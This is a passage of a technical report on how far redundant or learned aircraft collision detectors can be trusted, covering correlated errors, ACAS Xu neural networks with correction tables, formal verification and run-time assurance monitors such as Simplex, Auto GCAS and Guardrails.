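Independence is a demanding condition. It requires that an encounter that is hard for A be no more likely than any other to be hard for B. Suppose each algorithm finds 1 in 100 encounters hard, and 1 in 10 of the encounters that are hard for A are also hard for B. Encounters that are hard for both are then ten times as common as they would be under independence, but a tenth as common as they would be if A and B found all the same encounters hard.

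It is difficult to show that two real programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that the data from the 27 programs gave a positive correlation between the two universities' patterns of difficulty. A different experiment gave a negative correlation, but researchers had planted the errors, and Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They do think that programs built with deliberately different methods should do better together than programs from separate teams left to themselves, if each method is equally reliable on its own.

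That last condition matters when choosing a backup. Even if B's hard encounters barely overlap with A's, B may be so much worse overall that it also misses many of the encounters that are hard for A. The pair may then be less reliable than two separately built detectors that both use method A. Designers have even less guidance for two-out-of-three voting, because Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mixture of methods in that arrangement.

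### Two networks, or a network and a rule

Unlike the students' programs, learned detectors can share weaknesses that come from their training data. Suppose two companies train neural networks on the same archive of recorded traffic, and the archive contains few cases of one aircraft slowly overtaking another on a nearly parallel track. Both networks will have had little training on that geometry, even if their internal structures have nothing in common.

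Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors in language models, the systems behind chatbots. They compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and how 71 models answered another 14,042. In the set of 71, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would have given 33%. In the larger set the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A buyer who picks the two most accurate products may therefore get two that tend to make the same errors.

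In that study, a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. For an air traffic service, buying detectors from two suppliers would therefore be poor evidence that the detectors are different.

These agreement rates don't translate directly into missed conflicts, because they measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A detector can miss a conflict only by giving no alert, so the important question is how often two detectors miss the same conflict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared the errors of three language models in forecasting the outcomes of 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell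 together perfectly. The paper cites earlier work for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since an unlikely outcome is hard for any forecaster to predict, just as a turn without warning is hard for any conflict detector to predict.

Voting does not remove shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes this to correlated errors. Weaker models must also have lowered the vote's accuracy, but 15 reasonably accurate models with independent errors would have outvoted most of one another's mistakes. Judging by the 98.4%, a system that alerts whenever any one detector does would catch far more conflicts than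 a voting system, but it would also produce a great many nuisance alerts. The 98.4% is also inflated by lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple-choice.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained several types of model to predict California house prices. The errors of every pair were positively correlated, and the correlation was strong between the two neural networks. This fits Littlewood and Miller's account, in which a change of method reduces the overlap in failures without removing it. However, all of these models learned from the same data, so the result may not apply to pairing a learned model with a geometric rule, which does not learn from examples.

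The closest-approach formula from the first section of this report is a rule, so gaps in the traffic archive don't affect it. It works as well for a slow overtaking as for a head-on encounter, provided that both aircraft fly straight. It fails when an aircraft turns, but a network trained on thousands of arrivals may have learned where aircraft usually turn. Engineers therefore have a reason to expect the formula and the network to fail in different encounters, and they can test whether it holds. They have no comparable reason to expect this of two networks with different layers.

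Some encounters are hard for both the rule and the network. If a transponder reports the wrong altitude, both receive it, and neither can predict a turn that follows no usual pattern. They share more failures if engineers use the rule to label the network's training examples as "conflict" or "no conflict", because the network then learns to reproduce the rule's mistakes.

Correcting two detectors after they enter service can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this effect in conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The equivalent for learned detectors would be to add every missed conflict to both training sets. Each detector would improve, but the conflicts they still missed would increasingly be the same ones.

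Testing one detector against another can also hide errors that both share. Knight and Leveson warned about this in 1986, when some developers proposed treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Kim and colleagues measured this problem in language models by having one model grade the answers of others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If both detectors miss the same conflict, comparing their outputs won't reveal the error, so a test needs an independent record of what the aircraft did.

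Whether different versions fail independently has become a more pressing question because code is now cheap to produce. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cost was long a major obstacle to writing several versions, and people have begun to experiment with many versions now that language models can write them. If one model writes them all, or several models with similar errors do, their failures may be less independent than those of programs written by different people.

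### Mobileye's two subsystems

The most prominent current use of the optimistic argument is in cars. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds one perception subsystem with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each is meant to detect everything the car needs to avoid. Mobileye describes the probability that the whole system misses a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it.

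Mobileye's *True Redundancy* concludes from this that each subsystem can be validated with tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a design that merges the sensors' data before building a picture of the surroundings would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update. MacSurfer's *Car safety* calculates that if each subsystem makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two together should make one no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion.

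That product is the chance that both subsystems err within the same hour. Errors that last a second would have to coincide much more closely to matter, so on this point the calculation overstates the risk. MacSurfer objects to the assumption that the two sensing systems fail independently, and Eckhardt and Lee's result shows how much the estimate depends on it. Suppose that one driving hour in 1,000 is hard for both subsystems, perhaps because of heavy spray, and that all their errors fall in those hours. Each still errs once in 30,000 hours overall, but in a hard hour its chance of an error is one in 30. Both err in one hard hour out of 900, which is once in 900,000 hours of driving. The billion-hour claim would then be too high by a factor of about 1,000, even though separate tests of each subsystem would give the same results as if they failed independently.

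Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, has compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* uses the comparison to explain why the whole system is so unlikely to fail. The comparison works for faults that arise inside one phone, but it leaves out the case in which both phones face the same difficult task at once, as two subsystems in one car always do.

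Mobileye has a better case for independence than two teams who write similar software for the same sensor. Cameras and radar work on different physical principles, so different conditions should be hard for each, and Littlewood and Miller's covariance may then be small or negative. However, Littlewood and colleagues caution that different sensors reduce correlation between physical failures but not between design faults in the software that interprets the signals. They would want positive evidence from anyone who claims low correlation. This objection applies less to Mobileye's other claim, that a car can carry on with one subsystem after the other breaks down, because that claim does not depend on multiplying two error rates.

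Such evidence is hard to get from ordinary driving. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. In the example above, 30,000 hours of ordinary driving would include only about 30 hard hours and most probably no joint errors. Driving for 9,000 hours in the hard conditions alone would produce about ten joint errors, enough to show that the multiplication was wrong. An air traffic service could test two detectors the same way by running both on a large set of turning, climbing and slowly converging encounters and counting the conflicts that neither catches. This method covers only the difficulties that testers have thought to include.

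## A neural network corrected by a lookup table

If engineers had the right answer for every possible input, they could find all of a detector's errors before it entered service and store the corrections, instead of guessing which encounters to test. Researchers have tried this with neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Their backup lists the inputs that the network gets wrong, with the right answers. They call this list a safety net, but air traffic services already use that name for last-resort alerts such as STCA, so "correction table" is clearer.

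### The tables behind ACAS Xu

About once a second, ACAS Xu computes whether its aircraft should turn to avoid another, and which way. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, list the seven inputs to its horizontal logic: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The output is either "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. ACAS Xu therefore detects a conflict and chooses how to resolve it in the same step.

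The designers work out the choices in advance. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory changes the probabilities of what happens next, and each outcome has a cost. The expected cost of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate cost of the advisory. The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and weights each by its probability P. The minimum is the cost of continuing from s′ with the best advisory a′. A computer solves this for every state and stores the costs. In flight, the system picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

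For example, suppose the designers assign a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 1 to a turn. If flying straight on carries a collision risk of 1 in 1,000, its expected penalty is 10. If a turn reduces the risk to 1 in 20,000, its expected penalty is 1.5, so the system advises the turn. If the risk of flying straight on were 1 in 20,000, its expected penalty would be 0.5, and the system would not issue an alert. The designers' choice of penalties therefore sets the balance between missed alerts and nuisance alerts.

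The resulting tables are large. Boniol and colleagues worked with five, one for each previous advisory, and each covers almost 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a German Aerospace Center study, puts the unreduced output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after designers thinned out the grid, an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB (about 4.3 GB) of memory, while the latest versions of one widely used make of flight management computer have 512 MB.

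### The networks that imitate the tables

EUROCAE and RTCA, which write avionics standards in Europe and the United States, published the standard for ACAS Xu in December 2020. Its decision logic is in the tables. The neural networks come from a separate 2016 research proposal to store roughly the same decisions in less memory.

Even researchers confuse ACAS Xu with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes ACAS Xu as a set of networks due for installation in more than 30,000 passenger and cargo aircraft. A result about the research networks is weak evidence about either standardised system.

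The best-known set has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 50 nodes and takes up about 53 KB, so the whole set takes up about 2.4 MB.

This saving reduces accuracy. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched the table in 92.3% to 98.5% of states where its output was "clear of conflict", but in only 57.4% to 70.0% of states where its output was a turn. The turn regions are narrower and have more complicated boundaries, which makes them harder to learn.

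An overall average would hide this weakness. If nine in ten states were clear of conflict, the network with the lowest agreement on turns would still match the table 94% of the time. Some disagreements are not dangerous, such as advising a weak turn instead of a strong one, but the count also includes cases where the network gives no advice or advises a turn the wrong way.

### What formal verification has proved

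Researchers have also tried to prove that the networks behave safely, without comparing them with the tables state by state. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver for this purpose and applied it to a prototype of the networks. Each hidden node outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so once the solver fixes which nodes are active, the network reduces to linear equations.

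To check a property, the solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the property's conditions but produces a forbidden output. One property might be that an intruder directly behind, on nearly the same heading and no faster, should never trigger a turn. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the property holds for all inputs in the range, including those between grid points. A network with 300 hidden nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive nodes. The solver can skip most of them, but its running time still grows steeply with the size of the network.

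These proofs concern a single instant, but whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues therefore followed both aircraft through ten encounters, using sets of possible positions instead of single trajectories. In all ten, the networks kept the aircraft from a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

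*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) instead searched backwards from unsafe positions and found a counterexample. In part of the trace, the distance between the aircraft falls from about 4,200 feet to 1,800 feet in 11 seconds while the networks advise a weak right turn and then a strong one. The result applies to an early prototype, but it shows that ten successful encounters establish little about all the others.

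### Storing every disagreement

The correction table requires no proof that the network is safe. Engineers only need to know where it differs from the original table. In the German version, the procedure is as follows:

1. Engineers train the network on the whole table. They hold back no test data, because the network's task is to memorise the table.
2. They run the trained network on every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
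3. They store each point where the two disagree, with the table's answer.
4. In flight, the program rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks for that point among the stored entries.
5. If the point is there, the program uses the stored answer. Otherwise it runs the network.

The lookup table covers exactly the grid points that the network gets wrong, so no point is hard for both in the sense of Littlewood and Miller's model. Two independent detectors, by contrast, can still miss the same conflict. A less accurate network needs a longer table, but the combined answers stay the same.

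A French team proposed the hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* in 2021. The team checked regions instead of points, dividing the inputs into boxes whose edges lay on the table's grid values. For each box, verification software computed which advisories the network could give anywhere inside. The box passed if the table also gave each of those advisories there. A fast approximate tool cleared most of the boxes, and slower exact solvers, including Reluplex, checked the rest. Any box without a proof went into the correction table.

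To keep the work manageable, the team fixed the speeds of both aircraft and set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero, which left 304,000 boxes. *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from the French research institute ANITI, shows how the work grows when the speeds vary. With fixed speeds, checks on four variants took between 26 minutes and five days and proved 84% to 94% of the boxes. With varying speeds, there were about 36 million boxes. Checking one variant then took three days and checking another took 29, with about 93% of the boxes proved each time. The original networks would have taken more than a year to check.

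According to Christensen and colleagues, the French networks matched the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time in the two best designs. Accounts of the hybrids' size conflict. Christensen and colleagues report 122 MB and 218 MB, nearly all of it for the networks, with correction tables of only 162 kB and 39 kB. Boniol and colleagues cite about 65 MB for an earlier hybrid and attribute the growth to the correction table. The 122 MB figure is hard to reconcile with the 53 KB they give for a single network of similar width, so these totals are a poor basis for comparison.

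### The German study

Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Unlike the French team, they published their networks, correction tables and code, in 2026. Before training the final networks, they varied the number of layers, the number of nodes and the training method. Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes usually worked best. Training the final networks took about 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS on one workstation.

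| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both hybrids would fit in a 512 MB computer, and on the workstation they returned an advisory in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The study compares their sizes with the 4 GiB that the tables alone would need. This exaggerates the memory saved, because the 4 GiB figure is for much larger tables that also hold a score for every advisory, while the hybrids keep only the winning advisory.

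A plain array with one byte for each grid point, in a fixed order, would hold the same information. It would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either hybrid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB, smaller than its array, but the HCAS networks alone would still be larger than the HCAS array. The study shows that the correction method works, but at this scale it is weak evidence that a network is the best way to save memory.

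Boniol and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no correction. They write each state as 30 bits and store the decisions in a binary decision diagram, which asks a branching series of yes-or-no questions about those bits and reuses identical branches. Their diagrams for the five tables take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, and they confirmed that the answers match the original at every grid point. The diagrams can handle only one intruder because they leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when there are several. The German networks discard the scores too, so they should have the same limitation.

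### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues claim that the hybrids give the right output at every point on the discretised input grid. The claim is sound for the program they checked, because they compared every point. An aircraft computer might round numbers differently and change a close decision, so engineers would have to repeat the comparison on the program and hardware that will fly. They would also need ordinary protection against memory faults, since a corrupted network could make errors that are not in the lookup table.

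Real encounters rarely fall on a grid point. HCAS has a grid line every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that shifts its apparent position about 3,100 feet sideways. Because the program rounds first, the network never receives an unfamiliar input, but the answer may be for a noticeably different encounter.

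It is unclear how much this differs from the original system. Christensen and colleagues say the original implementations interpolate scores between grid points, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say ACAS Xu uses the nearest point. If the original system interpolates, the hybrid can give a different advisory from it between two points, even though the hybrid agrees with the table at both. The French boxes do cover the space between points, but the check is looser. If the table contains both "weak left" and "strong left" in a box, the network can give either one anywhere in that box and still pass.

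The simplified systems also leave out much of the real operating range. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet a second, or about 118 knots, whereas the standard covers 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that matching the full range would raise the number of states each HCAS network has to cover from 53,792 to about 1.2 billion, and the number for VCAS from about 4 million to 130 million. If the VCAS networks still got 2.23% of points wrong, the correction table would grow to about 7 GiB in its present format, more than the tables it is meant to replace. The compact format would reduce that to roughly 420 MiB, most of the memory in a 512 MB computer. A richer table might also be harder for the networks to learn. Christensen and colleagues warn against reading their sizes as estimates for a certified system.

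A network that matches the original table can still give poor advice, because the table itself may contain errors. Boniol and colleagues tested the original tables against ten safety properties that other researchers had checked on some of the networks. Four of the properties failed on at least one table. Either the tables contain poor advisories or the properties are badly chosen, and the researchers leave open whether the tables or the properties should be treated as correct. If a network gave a safer answer than the original table, the correction table would replace it with the original table's answer.

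Regulators also treat a reference logic as open to revision. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* tested a proposed change to ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, in simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. If the designers of ACAS Xu similarly revised a table, engineers would have to compare the network with the new table, rebuild the correction table, and probably retrain the network.

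The hybrid also does not protect against a bad sensor reading, because the network and the lookup table both receive it. A range check can reject an impossible value but not a plausible altitude error of 500 feet. Conventional tables are just as vulnerable to such errors.

### The case for certification

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning, with objectives for developers. Christensen and colleagues list eleven of these objectives that their method would meet or help meet, and emphasise three.

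Under objective LM-04, developers should provide measurable limits on how much worse a trained model may perform on new data than in training. EASA acknowledges that statistical theory often gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues answer that the gap in performance is zero, because no grid point is new. Under objectives LM-10 and IMP-11, developers should check the model against its requirements after training and again once it is part of the system. Here the lookup table is the requirement, and the developers have checked every entry.

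The argument on LM-10 and IMP-11 is strong if EASA accepts the table as the specification and the rounding as harmless. The argument on LM-04 is less secure. In June 2026 EASA proposed a new version of the paper that splits LM-04 into two parts, a limit derived beforehand and a limit confirmed afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say that checking every point meets the second part, but concede that statistical limits are still too loose to meet the first for large networks.

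The researchers made this mapping themselves, and the study reports no decision by EASA. The French team's 2022 follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, made a similar argument from a draft industry standard, with a disclaimer that it reflected only the team's reading of that draft.

### Why the method needs a complete reference answer

Pagetti (2022), presenting the French work in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, called ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the network stands in for something whose right answers engineers already have. For most learned detectors, nobody has a list of right answers. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, whereas machine learning infers rules from examples (*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, 2021). Developers often choose machine learning because nobody could write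 down the rules, and then nobody can fill in a complete table either.

A medium-term detector trained on recorded traffic has an archive that contains the outcomes of only some encounters. Even identical inputs can have different outcomes, because one crew turns early and another flies straight on. A table could store a probability of conflict for each input, but engineers would need a trusted model to calculate it, and they could then use that model as the detector.

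The number of inputs is another obstacle. One ACAS Xu table has about 90 million states. Three more inputs, such as wind, aircraft type and the position of the next planned turn, with 40 possible values each, would raise that to almost 6 trillion. At 20 microseconds per state, about the speed of the HCAS hybrid on a workstation, checking every state once would take more than three and a half years. A detector that works from camera images has far too many possible inputs to list.

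If a detector misses a slow overtaking in testing, engineers can still add that encounter and the right answer to a list. But the next slow overtaking will have slightly different speeds and distances, so it won't match the stored entry. Widening the entry to cover similar encounters creates a new rule, which could cause nuisance alerts. A detector without a complete reference therefore needs a backup that can respond to unlisted errors, such as a monitor that checks each output while the detector is running.

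## Monitoring an AI detector and switching to its backup

Engineers used simple programs to guard complicated ones before neural networks became common. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex, which, according to Crenshaw (2008), combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

### The Simplex design

The primary in a Simplex system performs well, but nobody can prove that it is always safe. Engineers have verified the backup, which is simpler but performs less well. A monitor watches the system while the primary runs, and a switch hands over to the backup when the monitor detects danger. Run-time assurance is the general name for such designs, and a later section covers the aviation standard for them, ASTM F3269.

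A sorting program shows why this can work. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a short check confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list again. The final answer is correct no matter how bad the fast program is, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

Simplex therefore relies on a different argument from N-version programming. Foo explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on Sha's paper, that splitting development effort among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability. Sha's answer was to back the critical functions with a simple, reliable core. Engineers then have to show that the monitor trips in time and that the backup works from whatever state the primary leaves the system in, but not that the primary and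 the backup fail independently.

### Handing over in time

The switch must act while the system is still in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. Switching only after the system breaks a limit is usually too late.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, write this condition as a formula. Let h be the margin to the nearest limit, such as the height above an altitude floor. From the present state x, the computer simulates what would happen if the backup took over now and flew for T seconds. The recoverable margin is

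H(x) = min { smallest h along the backup's path, h_b at the end of that path }

The second term, h_b, is positive if the path ends in a condition that the backup can hold indefinitely. As long as H is positive, the backup can still save the aircraft. The switch has to act before H reaches zero, even if h itself is still large.

Suppose an aircraft flies at 400 knots straight towards a boundary that it must not cross, and its backup is a level turn. The radius of the turn is

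R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At a bank of 60 degrees, R is about 1.35 nautical miles. Three seconds of rolling into the turn use up another third of a mile, so the backup has to take over about 1.7 miles from the boundary, or 15 seconds before the aircraft would cross it. One mile out, the aircraft has not yet broken any limit, but the backup can no longer stop it from doing so.

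### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses this kind of switch to protect human pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when a fighter is about to hit the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities.

The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Air Force Reserve Command says the system triggers when the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain. Because the recovery starts so late, the prediction has to allow for the height lost during it. The pilot can override the system.

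Testing ended in 2010. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. That is about 16 per flight, so the test pilots must have provoked them deliberately. If one recovery in 560 failed, there would still be a 5% chance of 1,670 successes in a row, so the tests alone support a failure rate below about one in 560 for the kinds of dive the pilots flew.

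Auto GCAS has a good record in service, although counts of the pilots and aircraft saved differ. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company's Israeli chief executive gave the same numbers as minimums in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

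Part of the difficulty is deciding what would have happened without the system. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves in F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard the warning and recovered the aircraft himself. A count of saves also leaves out both crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that weren't needed.

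A monitor can share a fault with the system it guards. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared after its pilot reported a mission computer malfunction that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. Some commentators argued that the system would have saved him, but a former F-16 instructor disagreed in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), saying that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

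Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a conflict detector, because terrain doesn't move. Developers have built a version to prevent mid-air collisions and combined it with Auto GCAS. The Air Force Research Laboratory said a single technical gap in the data link kept the combined system out of service.

### Blending instead of switching

A sudden handover can be disruptive, so Singletary and colleagues tried a gradual one on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to test autonomous flight. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

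command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βH)

While H is positive, β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. If H is a margin in seconds and β is 0.1, the backup supplies 5% of the command at 30 seconds, half at 7 seconds, and all of it at zero. The backup for the VISTA was a level 180-degree turn.

The team made five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed 14 test points. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break its limits, so the tests show how the filter handles unsafe commands but not how it would handle the particular errors an AI pilot might make. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. In another he flew straight at an invisible boundary. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary, and he then spent about 25 seconds commanding hard rolls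 towards it. The aircraft stayed inside the altitude limits and the boundary throughout.

When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the command at 4 g, but the real controls overshot in a way that the simplified aircraft model did not include. The model also left out wind. Because the mathematical guarantee applies to the model, engineers need extra margin to cover the difference between the model and the aircraft.

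When the pilot pushed against the altitude limit, the aircraft also bobbed up and down near it. As the margin shrank, the backup pushed the aircraft away from the limit. This restored the margin and gave the pilot more control, and the cycle repeated. Giving the backup more authority could have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. Collision avoidance with other aircraft is future work.

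Blending two systems' outputs is hard to apply to conflict detection because an alert is either on or off. If one system commands a climb and the other a descent, the average is level flight, which may be the collision course.

### Agent Mallard's last resort

Conflict resolution software needs a backup for when it finds no solution. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a research controller called Agent Mallard that has one. Mallard follows rules written with advice from air traffic controllers and does not use a neural network. Its developers, from the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, have tested it only in simulation, on a small set of scenarios.

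Mallard works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes. It simulates the next hour of traffic, finds the earliest conflict and tries remedies from a ranked list, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or sending one of them lower. After each attempt it simulates the whole sector again, because solving one conflict may create another. It applies at most three remedies in a row before it backtracks and tries a different combination.

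If every combination fails, Mallard searches for unoccupied flight levels, sends both aircraft there at once and alerts the human controllers. Kent and colleagues sensibly count this as a failure in their tests, since software that used the fallback for every conflict could otherwise look perfectly safe. The fallback abandons the aircraft's agreed exit levels and leaves the controller with a conflict the software could not solve.

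The published algorithm also doesn't meet the Simplex condition. It issues the fallback when the search runs out of options, without first checking how much longer a vertical manoeuvre would work. With five remedies to try at each of three steps, the search could simulate up to 155 candidate plans before failing, while the aircraft kept getting closer. The algorithm also returns the fallback without simulating it, so it may send an aircraft through occupied levels on the way to an empty one.

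Another of Mallard's checks comes closer to run-time assurance. Mallard accepts a plan only if the aircraft would also stay separated for 15 minutes with no further instructions. Kent and colleagues designed this check for a loss of radio contact, but it should also help if Mallard itself stops. Under the last accepted plan, controllers would have up to 15 minutes to take over, provided the simulation was right.

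Neither safeguard helps if the simulation misses the conflict, because Mallard then has nothing to solve and never starts the search that could lead to the fallback.

### Why a detector is harder to guard

A monitor for a flight controller can measure the aircraft's height, speed and distance from a boundary without knowing how the controller chose its command. A conflict detector usually gives no alert, which is correct only if no conflict exists, so its monitor has to detect conflicts itself to catch a missed one.

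An alert is easier to check than the absence of one. If a detector gives an alert for two aircraft, the monitor needs to examine only that pair. If the detector gives no alert in a sector with 20 aircraft, the monitor has to examine all 190 pairs, which takes as much work as the original detection.

A monitor that detects conflicts itself is a second detector, and it may do poorly on the same encounters as the first. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor a narrower task. A medium-term detector has to predict turns and climbs 20 minutes ahead. A monitor that predicts only two minutes ahead can use simpler geometry, but it leaves controllers much less time to respond.

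A monitor catches only the failures it checks for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, planted faults in the high-level commands of a simulated car, making it skip checkpoints, enter forbidden areas or run short of its travel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of them in 108 runs. The car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could finish its mission raised this to 73%. An air traffic monitor would have the same gap if it checked that a detector was running and answering on time, but not whether the detector had missed a conflict.

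### What can warn of a bad output

A monitor can check the detector's input instead of its output. Engineers record the range of speeds, distances and headings in the training data, and the system switches to the backup when an encounter falls outside it. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer, but separate limits on each value can miss an unusual combination. For example, a slow overtaking on nearly parallel tracks may have an ordinary speed, distance and heading difference, even if no encounter in the training data combines all three. Measuring how far an encounter is from the nearest training example can catch this, but engineers then have to choose the threshold for switching.

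Neither version catches errors inside the training range. The German networks for vertical collision avoidance gave the wrong advisory at about 814,000 grid points, all in their training data. An out-of-range monitor would have flagged none of those points, but the correction table lists them all. The monitor would also switch to the backup in some unfamiliar encounters that the detector handles correctly.

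A second option is to measure how uncertain the detector's prediction is. A network's own confidence score is unreliable unless engineers check it against actual results. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around each new prediction. Suppose a detector has predicted the passing distance in 99 past encounters that were not in its training data. Engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th, which is, say, 1.8 miles. In a new encounter of the same kind, the error has at least a 95% chance of being 1.8 miles or less. If the detector predicts a passing distance of 7 miles, the lower end of the range is 5.2 miles, just above the separation minimum. If it predicts 6 miles, the lower end is 4.2 miles, which is below the minimum, so the monitor switches to the backup.

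The 95% is an average over all encounters, most of which are not conflicts. If only 1% are conflicts, the detector could be badly wrong about every one of them and still meet the target. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by calibrating its monitor on unsafe cases only. The monitor warns a test pilot that a manoeuvre is about to exceed a limit on sideways acceleration. It predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares the prediction with simulated safe and unsafe flights.

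In simulation, the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen maximum. The monitor beat most alternatives, but not a simple check of whether the predicted acceleration was close to its limit. Feldman and colleagues think their method is more useful where nobody can write the safety limit as a rule. Air traffic already has such a rule, the separation minimum, so a learned monitor may offer little advantage there.

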